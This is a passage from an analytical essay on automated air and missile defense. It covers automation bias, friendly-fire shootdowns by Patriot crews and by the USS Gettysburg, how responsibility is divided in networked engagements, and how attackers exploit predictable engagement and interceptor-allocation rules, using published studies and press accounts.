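| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is more useful for judging a supervisor, because a supervisor matters only when the machine is wrong. Even the cadets made a wrong switch because of wrong advice in about one trial in twelve.

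The third row is the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, meaning unjustified distrust of a machine, and it probably overstates that distrust. The table is based on 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice that the design would give the cadets, so it apparently includes rounds in which the first answer already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start would then count as averse for keeping the same answer.

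The difference between the two groups is large, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are good at a task need advice less. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but the model can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove what caused the difference.

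The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public made hardly any distinction. The paper treats this as good calibration, which it often would be outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Commanders had told the Patriot crews of 2003 that the system was reliable, and cadets who respond strongly to such assurances might have trusted it too.

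The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, while a Patriot operator sees a track that the software has already labeled and has to find a reason to disagree. The cadets faced no danger or long hours of waiting, and the experiment didn't test cases where a machine fails to raise an alarm. The rates for operators on duty could easily be higher.

Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose, for example, that software makes one error in 10,000 tracks and its operators catch half of its errors, so that 0.5 errors per 10,000 tracks get through. If an upgrade halves the software's errors but the operators, now more trusting, catch only 10% of them, 0.45 get through,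 only 10% fewer than before.

### What changed after 2003

The first remedy, standby launchers, contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. After that, as Hawley recounts, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

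The Army then gave Patriot a function called Weapon Safe. When it is on, the system cannot engage a track without an operator's explicit consent. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that Weapon Safe has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the disadvantages. An operator can prepare a launcher without also authorizing a shot, which removes the ambiguity behind the second shootdown.

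The Army also tested a fire coordination center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the combat information centers of Aegis cruisers, so that the decision would no longer rest with two people in a van. The 2006 test included new software meant to correct the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the required standard in training, so the test can't show how well the new design would have worked with better crews. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly left out these problems.

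Training improved less than the equipment. Instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications, and courses include incidents like those of 2003. The laboratory and the Air Defense School tried a course in which crews practiced difficult cases and got feedback from experts. The course did well on every criterion, but according to Armed Forces Journal, units mainly acquired the extra training equipment and there was little follow-up on the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer, that soldiers still changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

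Another weakness of the current rules for choosing a mode is that they protect an aircraft only if the software recognizes it as one. Brookings reports from the Army's manual that crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically use automatic. In 2003, the software labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where there was none. The current rules would still permit automatic fire at both tracks.

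### Whether a few seconds can count as control

Bode and Watts conclude from such cases that human control over air defense has become meaningless in some situations. They catalogued 28 systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that operators can't deliberate because the systems are too fast and too complex. They also argue that each new automatic function took over a little more of the operator's work, and that armed forces came to accept the reduced role as normal without openly deciding that it was acceptable. They fear that this practice will lower the standard for human control in any future treaty on autonomous weapons.

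Under one proposal, international law would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to understand the situation, and to be able to scrutinize the machine's decision in each specific case. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado could perhaps have held fire, but they met none of the first three conditions. They didn't know about the classification errors, had no wider air picture, and had less than ten seconds to scrutinize the machine's decision.

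Hawley accepts much of this diagnosis. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automatic system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. He has also seen officials claim human control when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. He still supports automatic fire against saturation attacks, where operators who supervise too closely would let missiles through. For other situations, he wants crews who treat the system as fallible, longer training with difficult cases, and designers who test with real operators early enough to change the design. The cadet experiment gives some evidence that suitable people can resist bad advice, but the Army's record since 2003 shows how hard it is to get an institution to train them.

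Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 naval analysis, suggests gaining time by accepting more risk to the machine. Brookings reports his argument that an uncrewed system can wait for a clearer identification because only equipment is at stake. That could work for an uncrewed launcher or radar far from its operators, but not for a battery protecting a town, because waiting puts the residents at risk.

The downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 complicates the position of Bode and Watts. An Iranian crew shot down the airliner with a short-range Tor-M1 launcher. The operator had about ten seconds, couldn't reach his superiors, and, according to an Iranian commander, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the launcher was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to match the automatic criteria for one. If so,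 fixed limits on speed and height would have protected the passengers better than the operator's judgment did. Bode and Watts could answer that he did not meet their condition of adequately understanding the situation, but a crew with ten seconds and no contact with headquarters will often fail to meet it.

The dispute is therefore largely about when control has to take place. Bode and Watts consider the moment of use decisive. Applied strictly, their conditions would rule out automatic defense of the town nearest Gaza, because nobody can scrutinize a decision in half a second. The alternative is to require the same understanding from whoever sets the limits of automatic fire, since that person has hours to study the software's known errors and the expected traffic. This counts as control only if the limits still work when the software's label is wrong. Two such limits are a corridor closed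 to all automatic fire, which protects aircraft that stay inside it, and a rule that a second radar must confirm a missile track. The confirmation rule might have stopped the shot at the F/A-18, but it would also deny automatic fire to a battery that has lost its data links, when its crew has the least information and nobody to ask.

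## Sharing radars and launchers across a network, and who answers for the shot

A crew with working data links can use other units' radar data and ask other people what they know. Integrated fire control also lets one unit's radar guide another unit's interceptor, so the officer who authorizes the launch may depend entirely on measurements from somebody else's equipment.

### From several radars to one shot

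The US Navy's version is the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which links the radars of ships and aircraft. Kauderer, in *Air-Directed Surface-to-Air Missile Study Methodology*, describes a study of one use for it, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran from 1995 to 1998. Hills and the curve of the earth hide low-flying cruise missiles from a ship off the coast. In the scheme the laboratory studied, an aircraft tracks the missiles and sends the data to the ship through CEC. The process has six steps:

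1. Each radar sends its measurements to the other units.
2. Software corrects for small errors in each radar's record of its own position and direction.
3. Software decides which measurements come from the same object and merges them into one composite track.
4. For each ship and type of interceptor, software estimates the chance of a hit. A cruise missile can turn, so the study's model checked about 90 places where it might be when the interceptor arrived, and repeated the check every quarter of a second.
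5. Software recommends a ship and an interceptor.
6. The ship fires and sends course corrections until the interceptor's own sensor finds the target.

For the fifth step, the study chose a ship by applying a list of tests in a fixed order. The first tests favored ships that could engage "autonomously", presumably meaning without another unit's data, and then those with the highest predicted chance of a hit. Later tests compared the time of interception and the remaining stock of interceptors, and a coin toss settled any tie. Kauderer notes that a commander would need to be able to change the order. For example, moving stock to the top would save interceptors for later attacks but lower the chance of a hit now.

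Some recommendations were surprising. The software sometimes chose a ship twice as far from the target as another, because the farther ship's interceptor could more easily distinguish the target by its speed. In another case it recommended that a ship fire at a point behind itself. Kauderer thinks a commander without the software might not have made these choices under time pressure. That is a good argument for the software, but supervision is harder when an odd-looking recommendation is no longer a sign of an error.

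An interception in the study required 17 conditions to hold in the right order. If the conditions were independent and each had a 99% chance of holding, all 17 would hold 84% of the time. At 95% each, all 17 would hold 42% of the time.

### What the network adds

Merging makes tracks more accurate because radars measure distance much better than direction. Take two radars with the errors from the earlier simulation, 10 m in distance and 2 milliradians in angle. At 50 km, each locates a jet to within 10 m along its line of sight but only to within 100 m sideways. If one radar looks from the west and the other from the south, each is accurate where the other is poor. In both directions the combined error is

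$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{10^2}+\frac{1}{100^2}}} \approx 10 \text{ m}$$

The gain in warning time is larger. A radar at height $h_1$ can detect an object at height $h_2$, both in meters, out to about

$$4.12\,\big(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\big) \text{ km}$$

A ship's radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 10 m from 31 km away. At 240 m/s, the missile would arrive about two minutes later. For a radar aircraft at 7,500 m, the horizon for the same missile is 370 km away, which could give up to 26 minutes of warning. The interceptor may not reach that far, but the crew gains time to identify the object.

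A network also prevents wasted shots. If three ships each fire one interceptor at a randomly chosen missile out of three, some missiles get two or three interceptors and others none. With a kill probability of 0.8 per shot, an average of 1.2 missiles get through. If the ships agree on one missile each, the average falls to 0.6.

The Army's IBCS offers the same advantages on land. The launchers of a traditional Patriot battery depend on that battery's own radar and cannot fire if it is lost. With IBCS they can use another radar's data, as in the August 2025 test with a Patriot interceptor. The Navy had tested CEC in this way off Hawaii in early 1996, when the cruiser USS Lake Erie used data from radars on a mountain on Kauai to shoot down drones beyond its own radar horizon.

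These tests show that another unit's measurements can be accurate enough to hit a target, but they show little about identification, because everyone on a test range knows what the target is. Kauderer's study is further limited because it was a simulation in which laboratories around the country ran their own models and exchanged results by floppy disk and e-mail, so it couldn't show what happens when a real network is slow or drops out.

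### Duplicate tracks, old labels and shared errors

The merging software needs a limit on how far apart two measurements can be and still count as one object. If two neighboring radars track the same jet from 50 km away, each with a standard error of 100 m sideways, the difference between their measurements has a standard error of 141 m. A rule that merges anything within three standard errors, or 424 m, will almost never split one jet into two.

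But if one radar's compass direction is off by half a degree, its measurements shift by 436 m, and more than half of the time the rule will treat the jet as two objects. The software may attach the pilot's IFF reply to one of them, leaving a second object on the same course with no reply. Widening the limit to 700 m would fix this but would also let the software confuse two objects that fly 500 m apart. When they separate, their labels can be swapped, so that a missile is labeled "friend" and a friendly jet "hostile".

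Labels also go out of date. A jet at 250 m/s covers 15 km in a minute, so a one-minute-old IFF reply on the display marks a position the jet has already left. When software keeps an old label on a track through a gap in the data, it relies on a guess that the aircraft detected afterward is the same one.

The most serious problem is that units can share an error. If three ships identify an aircraft independently and each is wrong 2% of the time, all three will be wrong in 8 cases per million. If two of them copy the label from the third, all three will be wrong in 2% of cases. A captain who hears two other ships confirm "hostile" can't tell whether they identified the aircraft independently unless the network shows where each label came from.

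Shared position data can also look more accurate than it is. If ship A sends ship B a track with an estimated error of 50 m, and B sends it back, A's software may treat it as new evidence and lower the estimate to 35 m, although no one has measured anything new. CEC reduces this risk by sharing individual radar measurements rather than only finished tracks.

### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

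Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets that were about to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two aviators ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

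The Navy released its investigation a year later, heavily redacted. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the carrier group but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined three days before the incident, and its crew took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that preceded the shootdown. According to Air Force Times, the air-defense briefing for that night did not reach every unit.

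The crew had several possible ways to recognize the jets, and all of them had problems:

| Source of information | Problem |
|---|---|
| Link 16, a data link on which friendly aircraft report their own positions | Many losses in the days before, and an outage of about three hours that ended some two hours before the shots |
| IFF | Old replies on the display, missing replies in the newest coded mode, and replies that did not match up with CEC tracks |
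| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, because a helicopter was landing |
| The radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its radar |
| Knowledge of which jets were still flying | Observers on the cruiser believed that all had landed |

Any mismatch between IFF and CEC can produce the silent track described above, even when the pilot's transponder works properly. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had already identified "significant degradation" in the system that connected the Gettysburg with other units. The degradation affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination.

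The War Zone reports that word of the equipment failures did not travel properly up the chain of command, and that the operators on duty did not know the IFF was faulty. A little arithmetic shows how much that could matter. Assume that ten friendly jets return for every cruise missile that approaches, and that no missile ever replies. If the IFF misses 1% of friendly replies, the chance that a silent track is a missile is

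$$\frac{1}{1+0.01\times 10} \approx 91\%$$

If it misses half of them, the chance is 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. These figures are made up, but an operator who didn't know about the fault would have treated silence as strong evidence when it was weak. The carrier group also faced a real threat, and shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around that time, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

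Both launches came within about a minute. The group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the carrier group, gave no order to stop. A faster order would probably have come too late to save the first jet, and perhaps the second, but would have protected the third. The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

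The investigation treats the shots as the captain's decision, so the software did not fire by itself. Despite the Navy's different practices, the case resembles the 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado, because a person approved the engagements while relying on a false picture.

### What the Navy found, and whom it held to account

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors who doubt a decision keep speaking up until someone answers them.

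The investigators blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available. They also wrote that he was constrained by earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shots. They faulted people throughout the crew for missing warning signs and trusting the ship's technology too much.

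Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF fault existed "across the board", and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. If the fault affected many ships, a second cruiser with the same software might have made the same mistake. The Navy has since spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives.

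It is less clear what happened to the people involved. Press accounts say the Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025, which suggests punishment. But Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) lists a Navy notice of a change-of-command ceremony, which is also how a captain's normal term ends. Fleet Forces Command says the Navy relieved the captain of the Truman after a collision because it had lost confidence in him, but says nothing similar about the Gettysburg's captain.

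The Navy redacted all names and penalties. According to Task & Purpose, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved", but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The Navy may well have held some people accountable, but nobody outside it can check whether it did so fairly or went beyond the captain. The aviators had doubts early on, and Air Force Times reports that their accounts reached social media partly because they saw no corrective action and an apparent lack of accountability.

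### Two cases from Kuwait

The war with Iran produced two further cases in March 2026, and first impressions of both can mislead.

Three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on 2 March, local time, and all six aviators survived. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes the first American statement, which said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles at them. The newspaper relied on three sources familiar with the early findings, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Zougla's *Wall Street Journal*. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*, reported that the research service of the US Congress lists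 the three jets as friendly-fire losses, which supports the friendly-fire account but doesn't by itself identify the shooter.

If the newspaper is right, the case is not evidence about automatic ground systems, though it may still involve a network failure. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and it is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even with IFF off, the jets would not have been a legitimate target without some sign of hostile intent. An inquiry would also need to establish which tracks the Kuwaiti pilot received, who sent them, and how they were labeled.

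The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and wounded dozens. Neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone, according to the Army's report on the attack, which the Associated Press obtained in December. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7:00, loudspeakers announced an "all clear" at about 9:38, and the drone hit the command post some 20 minutes later without any alarm.

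A network can merge and share only what at least one radar detects, so an empty display may mean that the sky is empty or that no radar covers the lower part of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a low-flying drone is approaching. If the radars detect 90% of such drones, an empty display lowers that chance to 2.4%. If they detect 10%, it lowers the chance only to 18%, and an "all clear" based on the display would be nearly worthless. After a drone killed three soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the first explanation was that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone on its way home. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reports that the military's initial assessment pointed instead to a drone flying too low to detect. Better identification helps prevent mistaken labels, but detecting a drone that produces no track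 requires a different radar.

According to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, the Army's report neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline. The report says that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, but some of the soldiers disagree. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* relays reports that the unit asked for more drone protection in the week before the attack and never received it. Officers also told the Associated Press that two generals, whose side is not public, went ahead with the move to the port knowing it lacked drone defenses.

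An official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said the inquiry was meant to establish facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation. Its lack of blame therefore doesn't mean it found nobody at fault.

### Who contributes to a networked shot

The Gettysburg case makes it possible to list the people behind a single launch and what each of them could have done differently.

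| Contributor | What they control | On the Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and network crews | Quality of the data, and warnings when equipment fails | Reports of the faults did not reach the people who needed them |
| Software makers | How measurements and IFF replies become labeled tracks | The IFF fault existed on many ships |
| Rule writers and planners | Which tracks count as hostile, and who knows the flight plan | The briefing for the night did not reach every unit |
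| Senior commanders | Training, repairs, and whether a unit is ready to fight | The fleet commander admitted misjudging the risk |
| The captain and his watch team | The decision to fire | The captain approved the shots, and nobody stopped him |

In a fully networked shot, the radar and launcher could belong to different services or countries. When Kauderer's colleagues showed American officers that a ship could hit cruise missiles far inland, at least one general asked who was going to let the Navy do it. The software had picked a ship, but no one had settled who could authorize the launch. The question led the group to identify gaps in the procedures for joint air defense.

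### Whether responsibility disappears

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The problem can be worse with a networked shot, which could kill two aviators without any individual having acted negligently. A radar crew could send accurate data, a careful manufacturer could miss a rare merging error, a planner could write sensible rules, and a captain with ten seconds to decide could believe the label on the screen.

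Such a case is possible, but the Gettysburg was not one, because the investigators found many people at fault. Several had known that equipment was failing, and the failure was serious because that information didn't reach others. Dividing the work made each person's part look small, but it didn't excuse any of them.

Dividing tasks can also cause errors. If five people each have a 50% chance of catching a false track, about 3% of false tracks get past all five. If each checks less carefully because four others are checking, and the chance falls to 20%, about 33% get through, and each person can truthfully say that someone else should have noticed.

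The traditional answer is to hold the commander responsible for everything, as navies have long done with ship captains. This gives one person a strong reason to ask about broken equipment before a fight. The investigators applied this standard when they wrote that the captain could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his team's lack of proficiency. Command responsibility in the law of war is narrower and mainly covers commanders who knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Shooting down a friendly jet by mistake is not normally such a crime.

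It is fair to hold a captain responsible only for things he can find out and control. He can order a test of his own IFF, but he can't inspect the alignment of another ship's radar during an attack, or find an error in the software that merges the data. If he fires on another unit's data, a commander above both units has to be responsible for the quality of that data, and someone must name that commander beforehand.

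Good logs make it easier to divide responsibility correctly. For a networked shot, they would need to record the original measurements, every merge and split of a track, each change of label with its source and time, equipment faults and who knew about them, and what the captain's screen showed when he gave the order. An investigator could then distinguish a captain who ignored a "friend" label from one who never saw it. The same information would also help during the fight, since a display that distinguishes "no IFF reply" from "IFF not working" could have warned the operators on the Gettysburg.

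However, logs help only if someone is willing to use them. At Port Shuaiba, the disputed decisions were about where to put soldiers and how to protect them, which radar recordings don't cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in deadly Afghan drone strike* (2021) describes an inquiry that did look for misconduct, after an American strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The inquiry found breakdowns in communication and in confirming the target, but no individual fault. The strike involved no air-defense network, so software isn't the only thing that can make responsibility hard to assign. Investigators who look only for individual negligence can miss negligence by the organization.

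The claim that responsibility disappears is therefore too strong. But command responsibility and logs fix the problem only if somebody assigns the duties in advance and an independent inquiry can publish who failed in them. More punishment does not always help, because sailors who expect a penalty for reporting a fault may keep quiet, and the Gettysburg suffered from too few reports. Military aviation deals with this by separating the safety investigation, where witnesses can speak without incriminating themselves, from any disciplinary one. A networked air defense could do the same, provided both investigations take place.

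## How attackers exploit predictable engagement rules

An opponent can learn much about why a battery fires without the logs an investigator would need. The opponent can read published doctrine, gather intelligence, or watch which objects the defense fires at and which it lets pass.

Unlike the recorded air traffic in the earlier test on 600 tracks, an enemy reacts to the rule. Suppose a rule handles 999 kinds of attack correctly and fails against one. If attacks were chosen at random from these 1,000 kinds, the rule would fail 0.1% of the time. But an opponent who has found the gap can use that kind of attack every time, and then the rule always fails.

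Defenders can't make all their engagement rules unpredictable, because their own side relies on them too. A flight corridor protects a friendly pilot only if the battery respects it every time.

### Four rules that opponents can use

An opponent can estimate the limit of a battery that fires at every dangerous rocket until its launchers are empty. Hamas's barrage of 7 October 2023 pushed Israel's batteries past that limit. War on the Rocks lists exhausted stocks first among the weaknesses that the 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran exposed. An enemy may also destroy the launchers first to leave everything else defenseless, as Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues point out. In 2026, Iranian attacks damaged or destroyed parts of 15 American military sites, including air-defense equipment, according to satellite images that War on the Rocks cites.

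A shortage of interceptors can also create a rule that an attacker can exploit, as with the Ukrainian Patriot unit that fires single shots to save stock. If each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8, an attacking missile has a 20% chance of getting through against a single shot and a 4% chance against paired shots. To have a 90% chance of getting at least one missile through, an attacker needs 57 missiles against paired shots but only 11 against single ones. The unit may have had no better choice, but an enemy who knows its policy can plan a much smaller attack.

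Attackers use decoys to exploit identification rules. In June 1982, Israel flew decoy drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at them, which helped Israeli aircraft find the batteries. Russia has mixed unarmed drones with armed ones in its attacks on Ukraine. Suppose a defender has 20 interceptors that never miss. If 10 armed drones attack, it can shoot them all down. If 30 decoys that look the same arrive with them, and the defender fires at 20 of the 40 objects at random, five armed drones get through on average.

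Better identification helps, at least at first. Suppose an attack consists of 10 armed drones and 30 decoys. If the software recognizes 80% of the decoys and mistakes only 10% of the armed drones for decoys, the defender fires at 15 objects and one armed drone gets through. But because the defender now ignores whatever looks like a decoy, the opponent has a reason to make armed drones look like decoys.

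Cheap drones exploit a willingness to use expensive interceptors. In the Red Sea, as Gopalaswamy and Dant describe it, warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much. They say that the ships "lost the exchange while winning every engagement." Each shot could still have been right. Suppose a drone costs \$20,000, an interceptor costs \$2 million and has a kill probability of 0.9, and the drone has a 10% chance of doing \$200 million of damage to a ship. The fire-or-ignore rule compares

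$$0.1 \times \$200\text{ million} \times 0.9 = \$18\text{ million}$$

with the \$2 million interceptor, so the ship should fire. The price of the drone doesn't enter the calculation. It matters over a campaign, because the attacker can afford to send more drones. As the stock runs down, each remaining interceptor becomes more valuable, and once it is worth more than \$18 million to the defender, the same rule says to hold fire. Drones that never hit anything can therefore still open the way for later ones.

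Attackers can exploit a fixed priority order by combining fast and slow weapons. In April 2024, Iran launched slow drones at Israel hours before its ballistic missiles, apparently so that both would arrive at about the same time. Under the invented threat score from the earlier example, a ballistic missile 60 km away at 2,000 m/s arrives in 30 seconds and scores 0.9 for the asset it is aimed at. A drone 9 km away at 50 m/s arrives in three minutes and scores 0.4. It makes sense to engage the missile first, but if more missiles keep arriving, the drone stays at the bottom of the list. It reaches 0.9 only when it is 1.5 km away. Reserving a gun for slow targets would help, though that gun would sometimes stand idle during a missile attack.

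### Adaptation or just a large attack

A large attack strains a defense under any rule, so its success doesn't show that the attacker studied the rules. Showing that an attacker adapted to a rule would require evidence that the attacker knew about it and changed the attack because of it.

| Case | Sign of adaptation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bekaa Valley, 1982 | The drones were useful because crews would react to them | Hardly any |
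| Gaza, October 2023 | The opening barrage was far larger than before | Numbers alone can empty launchers |
| Red Sea drones | They cost about a hundredth as much as the interceptors | Cheap drones were what the Houthis could build and buy in quantity |
| Decoys in Ukraine | An unarmed drone is useful mainly if someone reacts to it | Little, though decoys work against almost any defense that must identify targets |
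| Iranian cluster warheads, 2026 | They opened above the reach of the lower layer | They also spread damage over a wider area |

The 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran provide much stronger evidence that attackers exhaust defenses than that they adapt to engagement rules. War on the Rocks reports that the cost exchange favored Iran until attacks by the United States and its partners reduced the number of incoming weapons. The fall in Iranian launches may therefore reflect destroyed launchers more than a new plan. The 2024 drone attack on American soldiers in Jordan is also doubtful evidence of adaptation, because the defenders probably never detected the drone.

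A predictable rule may be unsafe even if the evidence that attackers adapt to it is weak, because attackers with enough missiles to succeed without studying the rules have little need to study them.

### Ten assets and five interceptors

Game theory can measure what an attacker gains by knowing the defender's plan. Suppose a defender has ten equally valuable assets and five perfect interceptors, and must assign each interceptor to one asset before the attack. Each interceptor can stop one missile aimed at its asset. The attacker has ten perfect missiles.

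If the attacker can see the placement, the defender does best to put one interceptor at each of five assets. The attacker then destroys the five undefended assets with one missile each. It can also destroy two defended assets by sending two missiles at each, because each interceptor stops only one. The defender loses seven assets, and the attacker has one missile left over. If the defender instead put two interceptors at one asset and one at each of three others, the attacker could destroy eight.

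Now suppose the defender picks the five assets at random and keeps the choice secret. Each asset has a 50% chance of being defended. If the attacker sends two missiles at each of $k$ assets and one at each of $10-2k$ others, the expected number destroyed is

$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(10-2k) = 5$$

Placing interceptors randomly and in secret saves two assets without requiring more interceptors. The attacker can no longer be certain of the result and gains nothing by rearranging the missiles, since every such plan destroys five assets on average.

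Strauch's 1967 RAND Corporation paper, *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems*, solved the general problem, in which both sides know how many warheads and interceptors exist but neither knows where the other has assigned them. The title refers to the trick of hiding a pea under one of several shells. In one example, 3,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets defended by 2,000 interceptors. If the attacker knows where the interceptors are assigned, the defender saves no targets, because the attacker can send three warheads at each target and overwhelm its two interceptors. If the assignment is secret, the same interceptors save 400 targets on average.

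The defender leaves some targets undefended and gives others up to five interceptors, so the attacker wastes warheads on the undefended targets and sends too few at some of the others. *Preferential Strategies* finds that uneven plans beat uniform ones only under certain assumptions about the weapons and what each side knows.

### When the assumptions behind the plan leak

Hiding the placement isn't enough if the attacker can work out how the defender chose it. *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size* (Bracken, Falk and Tai, 1986) tested Strauch's plans against an attacker who knows the attack size the defender expected.

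With 1,000 targets and 3,000 interceptors, a defender expecting at most 3,000 missiles should randomly assign between zero and six interceptors to each target. An attacker who knows this and has 7,000 missiles can destroy every target by sending seven missiles at each, without knowing where any interceptor is assigned. If the same attacker didn't know the defender's assumption about the attack's size and used Strauch's standard mix, about 230 targets would survive.

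Preparing for a larger attack makes the defense weaker against a smaller one. A defender expecting 6,000 missiles leaves half of the targets undefended to protect the others more heavily. If only 1,000 missiles come, an attacker who knows the plan can send one at each target and destroy 500. A defender who had prepared for the smaller attack would have lost about 143.

*Robust preallocated preferential defense* proposes a plan that works reasonably well over a range of attack sizes but is not the best plan for any one size. The attacker in that model knows how many interceptors the defender has and that the defender is using a robust plan, but not where the interceptors are assigned. The plan protects the defender if its forecast of the attack size leaks, but does somewhat worse than a plan built on that forecast when the forecast is right.

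### Plans that still work when the attacker knows them

Another approach is to choose a rule that prevents the attacker from doing unusually high damage per missile, even if the whole rule is public. Metler, Preston and Hofmann (1990), in *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager*, trace one version, the Prim-Read defense, to the late 1950s. In this version, the defender decides in advance, without knowing the size of the attack, where to put interceptors and how many to fire at each arriving missile.

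Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, describes the aim as preventing "cheap kills." If $P(n)$ is the chance that $n$ missiles destroy a target, the planner tries to minimize

$$\lambda = \max_{n \ge 1} \frac{P(n)}{n}$$

This is the attacker's best return per missile. In Washburn's example, the defender has 11 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of killing an incoming missile, and a missile that gets past them has an 80% chance of destroying the target. Washburn's method gives the first plan in the table. In the second plan, the defender fires two interceptors at each missile until the stock runs low.

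| Missiles sent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prim-Read:** interceptors fired at the latest missile | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the target is destroyed | 10% | 28% | 42% | 54% | 72% | 83% |
| Return per missile | 10% | 14% | 14% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| **Two at each:** interceptors fired at the latest missile | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that the target is destroyed | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% | 80% |
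| Return per missile | 20% | 18% | 16% | 15% | 13% | 13% |

Against the second plan, an attacker gets the best return per missile by sending one missile at each of many such targets. The Prim-Read plan removes this advantage by firing more interceptors at the first missile. The attacker's return per missile is then nearly the same for two or more missiles sent at a target. Burr and Falk show in *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems* that the greedy method finds the best whole-number plan of this kind, so the calculation is easy even for many targets.

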